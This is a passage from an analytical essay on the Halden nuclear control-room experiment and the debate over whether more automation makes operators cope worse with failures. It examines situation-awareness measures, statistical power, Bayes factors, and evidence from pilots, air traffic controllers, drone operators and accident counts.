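The fault appeared in all three phases, which makes the valve easier to remember but worsens the problem of hindsight, because each crew had three chances to understand the fault before the questionnaire. A crew that understood it in the first phase and one that understood it only after the reactor trip could give identical ratings. SAGAT also relies on memory, but only of the situation a moment before the screens went blank.

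Endsley also complains that nobody has properly validated IPAQ. The original article supported it with two internal reports that outsiders could not obtain. Jamieson and Skraaning made the experiment's scales and instruments public in 2019, which lets other researchers inspect the questions but doesn't establish what the answers measure. In their 2018 slides, they say that IPAQ responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in another Halden experiment, on teamwork and task management. This is evidence that the questionnaire is sensitive, but to establish that it measures awareness, they would need to show that its scores agree with an accepted measure or predict how well operators perform. In the valve experiment, higher scores did not come with a measurably better response.

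The researchers' broader defence is that no measure of situation awareness has been validated well enough for process control, despite long efforts. They add that useful criticism of any measure requires close knowledge of the simulated plant, its procedures and the test scenarios. The lack of a well-validated measure makes it unfair to single out IPAQ. But if no available measure is reliable enough, a rise on one of them is weak evidence against the lumberjack model.

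### Why the laboratory did not freeze the simulator

The Halden researchers avoided SAGAT's method because they feared it would disturb the work they wanted to observe. The risk is considerable in a scenario built around one fault, because a question about relief valve 7 can prompt the crew to check that valve. Experimenters can hide the question among others about different equipment, but every stop still interrupts the crew while they are diagnosing a problem together. Loft, who doubts that IPAQ captured what operators knew from moment to moment, accepts that pausing a realistic simulation is difficult and often unwelcome.

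The laboratory had first tried eye tracking. Experts marked the parts of the displays that mattered in a given scenario, and researchers measured how much attention operators paid to them. In two studies, this measure correlated with SACRI, an established control-room measure that freezes the simulation, at r = −.52 and r = −.53. Scoring the eye movements by hand took too much work, so the researchers designed IPAQ to focus on what mattered in each scenario without using cameras or interrupting the simulation.

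The correlations are negative, presumably because low numbers on one of the two measures indicate good awareness. Otherwise, operators who looked at the right things would have been less aware. Even if so, the two measures share only a little over a quarter of their variation (.52² = .27). Neither study compared SACRI with IPAQ, and IPAQ also lacks the eye tracker's main advantage, a record of what operators were doing at the time.

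A chain of moderate correlations can also break. Suppose that IPAQ agreed with the eye-tracking measure as closely as that measure agreed with SACRI, and that all three ran in the same direction. The correlation between IPAQ and SACRI would then have to lie within these limits:

(.52 × .52) ± √[(1 − .52²) × (1 − .52²)] = .27 ± .73

It could be anything from −.46 to 1. IPAQ's origins make it reasonable to try, but only a direct comparison could show whether it measures the same thing as SACRI.

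Loft places the disagreement within a larger one over what awareness is. Some researchers regard it as conscious knowledge that people can report with the displays switched off. Others also include knowing where to look or which colleague to ask, and prefer to question people while the displays stay visible. Loft thinks IPAQ follows neither approach, while its designers describe it as a practical attempt to combine them. The second approach could have offered a compromise at Halden, with an experimenter asking about the valve while the simulation ran and recording how long the operator took to answer. The question would still have drawn attention to the valve, but it would not have stopped the work.

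SAGAT-style questions also have limits in a control room. Other researchers at the Halden laboratory point out that existing freeze techniques focus on trends in process parameters, but crews also need to know the condition of safety functions and of whole systems, such as the coolant and power supplies. An operator could answer every question about pressure correctly without realising that the plant had lost a backup.

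The sceptics also accuse their critics of a double standard. They point out that Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) freely accepted indirect measures of awareness in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, the meta-analysis behind the model. Three of the four meta-analysts later rejected IPAQ as unsuitable. The charge is a reason to be equally cautious about the meta-analysis's result on awareness, but it doesn't make IPAQ a better measure.

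### Overlapping confidence intervals

Endsley also points out that the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the four awareness averages overlap a good deal, and takes this as a reason to doubt that the conditions differed. That would be sensible if a different group of operators had worked in each condition. But the same operators worked in all four, so the overlap is little help in judging whether their scores changed.

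Six invented operators, each scored out of eight, show why:

| Operator | Low automation | High automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| D | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| E | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| F | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4.5** | **5.3** | **+0.8** |

The confidence interval for the average is 2.5 to 6.5 with low automation and 3.6 to 7.0 with high automation. These intervals overlap heavily because the operators differ so much from one another. Yet five of the six did better with high automation, and nobody did worse. The interval for the average change is narrower, from 0.4 to 1.3, and excludes zero. A paired test gives p = .004.

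A repeated-measures analysis, like the one used at Halden, removes the lasting differences between operators before it compares the conditions. The published intervals still include those differences, so the researchers are right that readers can't judge the result by whether the intervals overlap. They say they printed the intervals in a table instead of a graph to discourage this. The overlap does suggest that the average change was modest compared with the differences between operators.

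### Twenty-four operators or eight crews

A more serious statistical doubt is that the analysis appears to have treated the 24 operators, rather than the eight crews, as its units. Its 63 error degrees of freedom are consistent with 24 operators divided by crew position, or with 22 operators not divided by position if two sets of questionnaires were missing, but not with eight crews.

There is some reason to count individuals, since a supervisor may understand something that a colleague has missed. But the laboratory assigned the degree of automation to whole crews. If the experts' list was easy to match in one variant of the scenario, all three members of a crew would tend to score well in that run, regardless of the degree of automation.

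If the eight crews were the units of analysis, the same F of 2.68 would give a p of about .07 instead of .05. The linear trend is the better evidence for a rise, and it would initially remain significant, with an F of about 9 and p = .02.

Similarity between crew members would further weaken the evidence for the trend. For crews of three, a standard correction divides F by 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between crewmates' changes in score from one condition to the next. If ρ were .3, the divisor would be 1.6 and the trend's F would fall to about 5.6, almost exactly the threshold for p = .05. If ρ were .5, F would be 4.5 and p about .07. The researchers have not published this correlation, but they could calculate it from the original data. The p of .01 they report for the trend is probably too low.

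### The operators' own ratings

The same operators rated their cooperation with the automation as worse when it did more, and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty. With eight crews, the overall F must exceed 3.07 to be significant. After the correction, which divides F by 1.6, cooperation (9.2) and out-of-the-loop difficulty (3.2) remain above that threshold, but awareness (1.7) does not.

Wickens and colleagues treat the ratings as direct support for the model and accuse the sceptics of discounting answers that did not fit their conclusion. They ask why the laboratory collected such answers if they have nothing to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning agree that operators' opinions matter, but reply that experiments would be unnecessary if researchers trusted opinions blindly.

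Their other reply, that the model makes no predictions about operators' perceptions, is correct but narrow. According to the model, operators recover poorly because they lose touch with the process. Operators' reports of whether they felt this happening are therefore evidence about the proposed cause, even though they can't show that it made anyone slower.

Loft interprets the ratings as experienced operators anticipating difficulty. Such operators manage their own workload by postponing tasks, changing methods or accepting a good-enough result, which requires a sense of how close they are to their limits. The operators at Halden may have coped while recognising that one more unexpected event would have been too much. This would explain why the ratings fell and performance didn't. However, according to the notes on Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, the scale recorded how much difficulty operators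 had experienced in carrying out the procedure, not how much they expected. To test Loft's interpretation, researchers would have to add another unexpected event and see whether the crews with the most automation were the ones who failed.

Unfamiliar software is the easiest of the sceptics' explanations for the ratings to check. If it were the cause, the ratings should have improved as each crew gained experience over its four runs, but the researchers have not reported whether they did. Operators at Nordic plants described similar trouble with automated turbine procedures that were in regular use, so novelty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A prior dislike of automation or a wish to please the experimenters is harder to rule out, because operators always know how much the software is doing.

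The sceptics accept one questionnaire and discount another from the same operators, and the defenders do the opposite. But the two results need not conflict, because the IPAQ ratings were about the plant and the out-of-the-loop ratings were about carrying out the procedure. A crew with software running the valve test may have had more time to watch pressures and water levels, but a poorer idea of what the software had just done. This would also explain why awareness scores were higher but responses were no faster. A crew can tell from falling pressure that steam is escaping, but to close the right block valve they also need to know which relief valve failed to shut.

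## Whether the experiment could have detected a loss

The main nuclear experiment found no significant effect of automation on how quickly or how well crews dealt with the stuck valve. This counts against the lumberjack model only if the experiment would probably have detected a loss if there was one. Wickens and colleagues doubt that eight crews were enough. They say researchers who argue from a null result must make sure their experiment has enough statistical power and report how much it has.

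### How large a loss eight crews could reveal

An experiment's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, depends on how large the effect is, how many crews take part and how much their results vary. Researchers commonly plan for 80 per cent power.

Take the simplest comparison, in which each of eight crews deals with the fault once by hand and once with the most automated procedure. The analysis uses one number per crew, the response time with automation minus the response time by hand. Suppose, to take invented figures, that automation really slows crews down by 60 seconds on average, and that the differences have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 75 seconds. If the eight crews happened to show exactly this average and spread, the test would give:

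standard error = 75 / √8 = 26.5 seconds

t = 60 / 26.5 = 2.26

With eight crews, t has to exceed 2.36 to be significant. An experiment that measured the slowdown exactly would therefore still find no significant effect. In practice, the measured average would vary around 60 seconds, and about half of such experiments would detect the slowdown.

| True slowdown, in standard deviations of the differences | In this example | Approximate chance that eight crews reveal it |
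|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 seconds | 23% |
| 0.8 | 60 seconds | 50% |
| 1.0 | 75 seconds | 68% |
| 1.2 | 90 seconds | 83% |

A slowdown would have to be 1.16 standard deviations, or 87 seconds, for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. By convention, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. The experiment would need 15 crews to have the same chance of detecting an effect that size, and 34 for an effect of 0.5.

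A one-tailed test, which checks only for a loss, lowers the requirement to about 1.0, as does a trend test across all four conditions if performance worsens steadily. The overall test of the four conditions still requires about 1.2. With any of these tests, an experiment with eight crews would often miss a moderate loss.

The experiment's statistical power depends on how much the measured effect of automation varies from crew to crew, because the analysis compares each crew with itself. Wickens and colleagues say, less precisely, that it depends on the variance between crews. The effect probably varied a lot, since Skraaning and Jamieson report that the time crews took to close the block valve depended on the disturbance and on the other work accumulating.

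### The reanalysis with two more scenarios

Skraaning and Jamieson accept that statistical power "may have been on the weaker side" for response time and task performance. In response, they point to the larger analysis in *The Harder They Fall?*, which added data from two more test scenarios and again found no significant effect (p = .78 and .70). They give its power as 0.94 and complain that Endsley ignored it when repeating the objection about sample size.

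A power of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a particular size. McKay et al. (2023), in *On the reproducibility of power analyses in motor behavior research*, list what a power analysis has to specify, including the main hypothesis, the effect of interest and the statistical test. Skraaning and Jamieson's rejoinder gives the power but not the effect. Such incomplete reporting is not unusual. In three human-movement journals that McKay et al. cite, only 13 per cent of the studies from 2019 to mid-2021 included a power analysis.

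The missing number matters a great deal, as the simple paired comparison shows:

| Independent paired comparisons | Loss detectable with 80% power | Loss detectable with 94% power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 standard deviations | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 24 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

An experiment with only eight crews can have a power of 0.94 if the loss is large enough. Using three scenarios instead of one would increase the number of independent comparisons from eight to 24 only if different crews supplied the extra data.

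Suppose the standard deviation of 75 seconds has two sources. Crews differ in how much automation slows them down (45 seconds), and each crew's times also vary from run to run, depending on things like who happened to be looking at which screen (60 seconds). Together these give √(45² + 60²) = 75. Averaging three scenarios for each of the same eight crews reduces the run-to-run variation but not the differences between crews, so the standard deviation falls to √(45² + 60²/3) = 57 seconds. The slowdown detectable with 80 per cent power then falls from 87 seconds to 66. With 24 separate crews running one scenario each, it would fall to 45.

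The sceptics have a strong case if the 0.94 refers to a small loss, since the experiment would have missed a real loss of that size only 6 per cent of the time. But if it refers to a very large loss, the reanalysis does not rule out smaller losses that would still matter to a plant operator.

The earlier literature offers little help in choosing the effect size. The 2014 meta-analysis averaged ranks, so it gives the direction of the expected loss but not its size. McKay et al. (2023), in *Low prevalence of a priori power analyses in motor behavior research*, also warn that pilot studies give imprecise estimates and that selective reporting can distort meta-analyses. For a control room, the sensible choice is the smallest delay that would matter to the plant, which process experts could estimate for each scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson themselves endorse planning experiments around "practically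 significant effects".

### Power calculated from the result

Endsley accuses the two researchers of arguing that statistical power is unimportant. They reply that they objected only to observed power, which is an experiment's probability of detecting an effect, calculated by assuming that the true effect equals the one the experiment found.

Observed power only restates the p-value. In a simple two-sided comparison, a result of p = .05 has an observed power of about 50 per cent, p = .30 about 18 per cent, and p = .78 about 6 per cent. Every clearly non-significant result will therefore seem to come from a weak experiment, even if the experiment had thousands of participants and there was no real effect to find.

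With p-values of .78 and .70, observed power would be very low, so Skraaning and Jamieson must have calculated their power of 0.94 for an effect size they chose on grounds other than their results. That method is legitimate, and publishing the chosen effect size would settle much of this part of the dispute.

A confidence interval would be more useful still. Suppose the larger analysis put the effect of high automation between 12 seconds faster and 16 seconds slower. That would rule out any serious delay. An interval from 60 seconds faster to 80 seconds slower would have the same p value, about .78, but would rule out very little. Endsley asked for the direction of the performance results, and Skraaning and Jamieson took this as an invitation "to report speculative trend results as systematic effects". Reporting the average with its interval would not present a trend as a systematic effect,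 and it would show readers how large a loss remains possible.

According to Loft, the two sceptics also suspect that lumberjack effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. They may be right, and designers could accept a trivial effect. But showing that an effect is trivial requires a narrow interval around the estimate, and so more data than showing that an effect is large.

### What Bayes factors would add

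A significance test can give grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that automation has no effect, but a non-significant result does not measure how well the data support it. Loft therefore recommends Bayes factors, both for future experiments and for new analyses of old ones, including this one. Here, the Bayes factor would be the probability of the data if automation has no effect, divided by their probability if it causes a loss. Loft treats a factor above 3 as weak evidence, above 5 as moderate, above 10 as strong and above 100 as very strong. A factor near 1 would mean the data fit both hypotheses about equally well.

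The calculation needs a prediction from each side. "No effect" is already precise, but "a loss" is not. Suppose that eight crews were on average 5 seconds slower with automation, with the standard error of 26.5 seconds from the earlier example. If the lumberjack model predicts a loss of L seconds, and the standard error is taken as exact, then:

Bayes factor = exp[((5 − L)² − 5²) / (2 × 26.5²)]

| Predicted loss | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
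|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1.2 |
| 60 seconds | about 8 |
| 100 seconds | about 600 |

The same eight crews provide almost no evidence against a loss of 20 seconds but overwhelming evidence against a loss of 100 seconds. Real analyses usually spread the prediction over a range of loss sizes, but the result still depends on the range. *Improving Your Statistical Inferences*, a statistics textbook, lists misunderstandings about Bayes factors, including failing to specify the competing models and failing to treat the factors as relative evidence.

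Skraaning and Jamieson know Bayesian methods from research on human reliability. They worry that prior beliefs about which hypotheses are plausible can be highly subjective and lead to ambiguous results. They fear replacing "one broken method with another", though they acknowledge that a concerted effort might solve the problem.

Their worry applies to only one part of the method, the size of the loss that the lumberjack model is assumed to predict. A Bayes factor depends on that size, and the choice is open because the model gives only the direction of the effect. How likely anyone thought the model was beforehand does not affect the factor. The two camps could agree on several sizes before looking at the data and report a Bayes factor for each. The defenders would then have to say how big a loss they expect in a control room, which they have not had to do so far.

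### Repeated faults and the order of the runs

Every run contained a stuck relief valve, so crews may have been expecting a fault from their second run onward. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a command-and-control study of the "first automation failure effect", in which people respond poorly when automation first fails and may improve as they learn how far to rely on it. Loft makes this criticism of both the Halden experiment and the field in general. Most studies present several failures in one session and only a handful present just one, so the defenders cannot treat this as a flaw of the Halden experiment alone.

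Analysing only the first runs, the obvious remedy, would leave just two crews in each condition, even if the crews happened to divide evenly. With two crews in each condition, the observed difference between two conditions would have to exceed 4.3 standard deviations to be significant. An even division was also far from certain. If the laboratory drew each crew's order independently, there was about a 38 per cent chance that at least one of the four conditions never came first.

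Endsley also objects that the researchers did not report a test for order effects, which could have hidden a difference between the conditions. The random order that Skraaning and Jamieson defend keeps practice from favouring any condition on average, but practice still adds variation to the results.

Suppose that crews get 30 seconds faster with each run. If one crew uses the most automated procedure in its first run and works manually in its last, and another crew does the reverse, practice alone adds 90 seconds to the first crew's difference between the two conditions and subtracts 90 from the second's. In the earlier example, this would raise the standard deviation of the differences from 75 seconds to about 93, and the slowdown detectable with 80 per cent power from 87 seconds to about 108. If the researchers still have a record of the run order, they could remove most of this extra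 variation by including each run's position in the analysis.

Practice could also hide a loss, and such an analysis would not easily correct for it. A crew that has already found the right block valve while working by hand knows what to look for when the software stops in a later run, so the results don't show the harm that automation would have done to an unprepared crew.

### The kind of task

Endsley suggests that the task may have protected the crews. She argues that high levels of automation do more harm in continuous control, such as steering, and in work where people queue actions for the machine to carry out. The Halden crews worked through a checklist with steps in a fixed order, so a crew that took over could read back through them to understand the current situation, whereas a pilot who takes over from an autopilot has no list of past steps. Endsley adds that the procedure displays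 may have shown clearly what the software was doing.

This experiment provides no evidence for either suggestion, and Endsley does not claim to know that either factor made the difference. Both are reasonable hypotheses, but they would limit where the lumberjack model applies. Procedures are central to control-room work, so if checklist tasks are largely exempt from the lumberjack effect, the model is much less useful to people who design procedure software. Skraaning and Jamieson agree that many factors may alter the effect of automation, but they object that the model does not include them.

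The researchers deny Endsley's other explanation, a lack of competing tasks, and their denial is convincing for the later phases of each run. If competing tasks bring out the harm that automation does, that harm should have appeared in the response times from those phases. These tasks are the feature of the experiment that best answers Endsley, but they differed from one variant to the next. This made the response times more variable, which is one reason the experiment needed more than eight crews.

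### One slope out of two

The lumberjack model predicts that as automation increases, routine performance improves and performance during failures gets worse. The experiment did not measure routine performance, as Wickens and colleagues object, so it could test only the prediction about failures.

The invented scores below show what this leaves open. Higher scores are better.

| | Routine work, low to high automation | After a failure, low to high automation |
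|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 70 to 90 | 60 to 45 |
| Benefit without a loss | 70 to 90 | 60 to 60 |
| No effect of any kind | 70 to 70 | 60 to 60 |

Given enough statistical power, the Halden experiment could tell the trade-off from the other two patterns, but it could not tell those two apart. If automation improves routine work without making its failures harder to handle, designers should welcome it and the lumberjack model is wrong about that system. If automation changes nothing, the versions of the software may have been too similar in practice to test the model seriously. The smaller FITNESS experiment did measure routine work and found that automation improved it, but with different people and in another simulator.

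Without a measure of how routine performance changes with automation, it is also unclear what it means to fall "harder". In the pattern of benefit without a loss, performance drops from 70 to 60 when a lightly automated system fails and from 90 to 60 when a highly automated one does. The second drop is three times as large, although people cope with the failure equally well. Wickens and colleagues' statement that failures degrade performance "more" under higher automation could describe this pattern. But the meta-analysis reported that performance during failures itself got worse, and only that finding gives a designer reason to fear that more automation will make a failure harder to handle. The Halden experiment bears on that question, so the missing measure weakens the sceptics' case less than the small number of crews does.

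The sceptics have changed how they classify the result. In a table in their 2018 article, Jamieson and Skraaning put the experiment's zero for performance in the column for routine work and left the column for return to manual control empty. The slides for their talk that year do the same. In the abstract of their 2020 article, they refer to "failure task performance". There is an innocent explanation, since the meta-analysts' column for return to manual control covers only complete breakdowns of the automation, and the procedure software had not broken down. But the earlier entry fits the defenders' reading, in which the crews were managing a plant fault with automation that still worked.

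### A tendency or a law

Even a much larger experiment would not have ended the argument, because Skraaning and Jamieson read the model as a universal prediction and Endsley reads it as a statement about probabilities. In Endsley's view, the size of the added risk depends on factors such as competing tasks, time on task, display design and training.

The sceptics' reading has some basis, since the model's four predictions are stated without exceptions. But the model's defenders do not predict a loss in every control room. Wickens and colleagues write that realistic studies will help establish whether the effects found in the laboratory are as strong, weaker "or perhaps nonexistent" in complex settings.

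The difference also affects how much an experiment with eight crews can show. Suppose that crews lose touch with the plant in 10 per cent of runs with little automation and in 20 per cent of runs with a lot. The second figure is plausible for Halden, where the 2009 search found probable cases in about 12 per cent of runs. With eight runs in each condition, researchers would expect about one case with low automation and one or two with high. There would be a 42 per cent chance that the highly automated runs produced no more cases than the others, even though the risk had doubled. To detect the doubling with 80 per cent power, researchers would need about 200 independent runs in each condition, 25 times as many as the main experiment had. Fewer runs could be enough if researchers measured response times, which carry more information than a count of rare lapses, but only if lapses reliably show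 up as delays.

One good experiment would be enough to refute the universal reading. It would need professional crews, a failure that both sides had accepted in advance, and a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any loss that matters. The Halden experiment used professional crews. Whether the reanalysis is precise enough depends on the effect size behind the 0.94.

Evidence against Endsley's reading would require many realistic runs, including some with competing tasks and uninformative displays, in which trouble was no more common with high automation than with low. Accidents cannot provide evidence either way without a count of how often crews with less automation got into similar trouble. Endsley and the other defenders would also have to say beforehand how large an increase they expect and under which conditions. Otherwise they could attribute any null result to a good display,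 a well-trained crew or luck.

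## Evidence from professionals in aviation, air traffic control and the military

Four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis tested professionals rather than students. Jamieson and Skraaning considered these four together with their own result from the Halden crews and found "little empirical evidence" for the lumberjack model's predictions in complex work. The meta-analysts had examined the same four experiments and seen no sign that expertise changed the trade-off.

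The scores below are the meta-analysts' Kendall's taus. A dash means that the experiment contributed no score.

| Experiment | Participants | Doing their own job? | Routine performance | Return to manual control | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing aid (2001) | 27 commercial pilots | Yes, with a new aid | 1 | – | – |
| Conflict aid (2005) | 20 air traffic controllers | Yes, under future traffic rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
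| Drone scheduling aid (2007) | 12 students, cadets and military personnel | No | 0 | – | 0 |
| Drone routing aid (2009) | 6 Air Force personnel | No | −.816 | – | 0 |

The two sides disagree mainly about how people cope when automation fails, and the table has only one score for professionals on that, the controllers' zero. Jamieson and Skraaning expected the model to predict student performance better without these four experiments. Dropping them does raise the average tau for routine work from .51 to .66, and it moves the average for awareness from −.29 to −.40. But the average for the return to manual control moves only from −.34 to −.38, because eight of its nine scores came from students. The scores therefore can't show whether professionals' performance suffers less when automation fails, though the experiments themselves provide more evidence.

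### Pilots with wrong advice about ice

Ice can make an aircraft stall by disturbing the airflow over the wings or the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. After a tailplane stall, the pilot pulls the control column back and raises the flaps. Because these remedies are roughly opposite, a pilot who mistakes one stall for the other can make matters worse.

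Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays meant to help pilots deal with ice. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was. Nine had a command display, which showed what to do about it, and nine had neither. The command display has the higher degree of automation because it selects an action as well as analysing the information.

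*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives more detail on the set-up. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aids gave correct information 70 per cent of the time.

Without an aid, pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time. With correct information the figure fell to 18 per cent, but with wrong information it rose to 89 per cent. If those rates applied to all the approaches, the overall figure with an aid would be:

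(.70 × 18.1) + (.30 × 88.9) = 39.3 per cent

The pilots would have been better off without the aid. It would have had to be right about 83 per cent of the time to leave them no worse off, assuming that they relied on it to the same extent. They would probably rely more on a better aid, which would make each remaining mistake more dangerous.

This is a large loss among professionals doing something close to their normal work. The 89 per cent figure combines the two displays, so most of the loss comes from having an aid that can be wrong. But Sarter and Schroeder also found that wrong information was especially harmful with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The command display finding fits the boundary that the meta-analysts proposed between analysing information and choosing an action.

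The meta-analysts did not count the aid's mistakes as a return to manual control, because the aid kept giving advice, so they left the result blank. Jamieson and Skraaning copied the blank into their own table, which therefore omits the clearest harm from faulty automation in any of the four experiments, although they describe this one as having professional pilots, a full-scope simulator and complex scenarios. Endsley's later reply to the sceptics discusses the other three experiments but not this one.

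The sceptics could fairly answer that the pilots were not out of the loop, since they were flying the approach and had been given false information. A survey from the same research programme suggests that experience failed to protect them because they could not check the aid. Of 386 regional airline pilots who responded, 93 per cent said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit. The Halden crews could look up the position of each valve, so the pilots' result doesn't mean that control-room crews would fail in the same way.

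### Controllers and one missed conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed scheme in which pilots and controllers share decisions. An automated aid warned the controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second experiment the aid was imperfect, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

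That summary suggests a small lumberjack effect, but the meta-analysis scores the study zero on every outcome. Endsley reports p = .01 for the benefit in normal situations and p = .14 for the loss when the aid was unreliable. The zero for the loss follows the meta-analysts' rule, but the zero for the benefit is harder to explain. The meta-analysts combined several measures of routine performance where a study had them, so another measure may have shown the opposite, but they give no reason for this score.

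The awareness score is also puzzling, because Endsley says the study did not measure situation awareness. The meta-analysts may have inferred it from the controllers' mistakes, as they did elsewhere.

If the loss had been significant, rather than having a p of .14, it would have scored −1 instead of 0, because there were only two conditions. The average tau for the return to manual control would then have been −.45 instead of −.34, and its two-tailed p would have fallen from .06 to about .03, below the usual threshold. The meta-analysis's evidence for a loss missed that threshold because of how 20 controllers responded to one conflict.

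Endsley adds that the controllers always worked with the unreliable aid last. Practice could therefore have hidden part of the loss, though tiredness could have exaggerated it. By the calculation used for the nuclear crews, an experiment in which 20 people each work under both conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A p of .14 in such a comparison corresponds to an observed difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The experiment was large enough to detect a big loss, but a moderate one remains quite possible, so the result doesn't give either side much support.

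In another simulation with certified controllers, the controller who handles flight data looked less at the radar display and more at the decision aid when there was more automation. Controllers also trusted the automation more at higher levels of automation, and where expert observers saw a difference in performance, it was better with more automation. These results fit both the defenders' account of reduced monitoring and the benefit for routine work. But controllers who look at the radar less may still keep track of the traffic, since a good aid may show much of the same information.

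### Two small experiments with drones

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, asked participants to supervise four simulated armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Each target had a time window, and participants could ask for a delay if they expected to be late or too busy. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. The researchers compared four versions of the software:

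- "manual" listed targets and times in a text table
- "passive" showed the same information on a coloured timeline
- "active" added warnings of busy periods and suggested how to avoid them
- "super-active" kept the timeline but armed and fired the weapons itself, unless the operator vetoed the action

The 12 participants in this experiment included undergraduates, graduate students and people in officer training as well as active-duty military personnel, and they were doing a job that did not yet exist. It is therefore too generous to count this as one of three experiments with experts, as the meta-analysts did, or to describe the participants as active-duty military personnel, as Jamieson and Skraaning do.

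Endsley reads the experiment as evidence that the highest degree of automation made performance worse, citing p = .07. That is close to the published p of .076, which comes from an overall test of whether the four versions differed. The worst version was "active", the second most automated. In the busier session it scored significantly below the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. In a longer report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that the most automated version performed best on several measures.

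The "active" version did badly because its display highlighted busy periods that might occur up to 15 minutes later. Participants under pressure treated distant, uncertain predictions as seriously as near ones. They tried to perfect the whole schedule and asked for an average of 27 delays in the busier session, compared with 16 or fewer with any other version. Although nothing had failed, a feature meant to help had given participants extra work when they were already under pressure.

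The zero in the meta-analysis hides this dip, but Kendall's tau is also a poor measure of it. If the meta-analysts had ranked the "active" version last and the other three as tied, tau would have been only −.24. The order of the versions is also questionable. "Super-active" took over the firing but dropped the scheduling advice, so it automated a different part of the job than "active" did, rather than simply more of it.

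The nearest thing to an automation failure came when a chat message cancelled a target that was already in the plan. In the "super-active" version, the software would still attack the target unless the operator, who had at most 30 seconds' notice, stepped in. Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones. They made the most such errors with the highest and lowest degrees of automation, though the differences were not significant. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that people using the "super-active" version trusted the software too much, which may be true but can't explain the errors of participants who fired the weapons themselves.

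Participants with "super-active" also answered questions about what was happening at the time somewhat better (p = .084), but did no better on questions about what would happen next. The first result resembles the rise in awareness scores at Halden and supports Endsley's point that automation can free people's attention.

With only three people per version, however, none of these results is firm. In a simple comparison of two groups that small, their averages must differ by more than 2.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the experiment could detect only a very large effect of automation.

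The 2009 experiment by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff was also very small. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises what is evidently the same study. Participants planned routes for one or three simulated drones at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high, because they spent time checking the advice of an imperfect aid. According to the meta-analysts, the participants were Air Force personnel who were new to the task.

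Interpretations of this experiment differ even more. The meta-analysts entered the slower work as −.816 for routine performance. This was the only negative score among 16 experiments, and it counts against the promised benefit of automation. The sceptics cite the experiment as evidence against the lumberjack effect. Endsley sees a trend in favour of the effect, because people with more automation were slower when the aid was unreliable (p = .16). Endsley also notes that the researchers attributed the lack of statistical significance to the small sample.

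Six participants are too few to decide between these readings. Even if each of them worked at every level, the difference between two levels would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The label "routine" is also doubtful for work with an aid that made mistakes. Slower work is not clearly a failure here, because a careful supervisor should take time to check an imperfect aid, and these participants were, if anything, vigilant rather than complacent.

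### What accident counts can show

Endsley's answer to the shortage of experiments with professionals is to point to accidents. Valerie Gawron compiled a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, which Endsley sorted by the kind of human difficulty involved. Some events had more than one:

| Difficulty | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Out of the loop or lacking situation awareness | 58% |
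| Trouble directing or operating the automation | 36% |
| Confusion about what the automation was doing | 27% |

The first figure corresponds to 15 events. It is good evidence that experienced crews can lose track of what an automated aircraft is doing, that the consequences can be serious, and that the problem is not limited to students in laboratories.

Automation can also plausibly make a problem harder to handle by hiding its signs. Bragg and colleagues write that autopilots have contributed to many icing accidents by masking the effect of ice on the controls. A pilot flying by hand may feel the aircraft respond differently, but an autopilot compensates for the change, so the pilot has to notice it from a falling airspeed or an unusual trim setting. In the researchers' computer simulations, an autopilot holding altitude in severe icing could stall the aircraft, especially at low speed,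 because it could raise the nose but not add power.

The list can't show that more automation makes such accidents more likely. Gawron selected events because automation was involved, so the list leaves out accidents in which pilots lost awareness while flying with little automation, as well as flights on which automation prevented an accident. Since most airline flying is highly automated, most airline accidents will involve a lot of automation even if automation makes flying safer.

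Dividing accidents by the number of flights would help, but it would not quite test the lumberjack model, which predicts what happens once automation has failed. Some invented figures show the difference:

| | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 1 million | 9 million |
| Automation failures | 300 | 900 |
| Accidents after a failure | 3 | 15 |
| Accidents per million flights | 3.0 | 1.7 |
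| Accidents per 100 failures | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In this example, the more automated aircraft are safer to fly in because their automation fails less often. Yet each failure is more likely to end in an accident, as the model predicts. If the "less automation" column had 400 accident-free failures instead of 297, and the "more automation" column had 1,985 instead of 885, the accident rate per failure would be about equal in the two columns, but a list of the 18 accidents would look the same.

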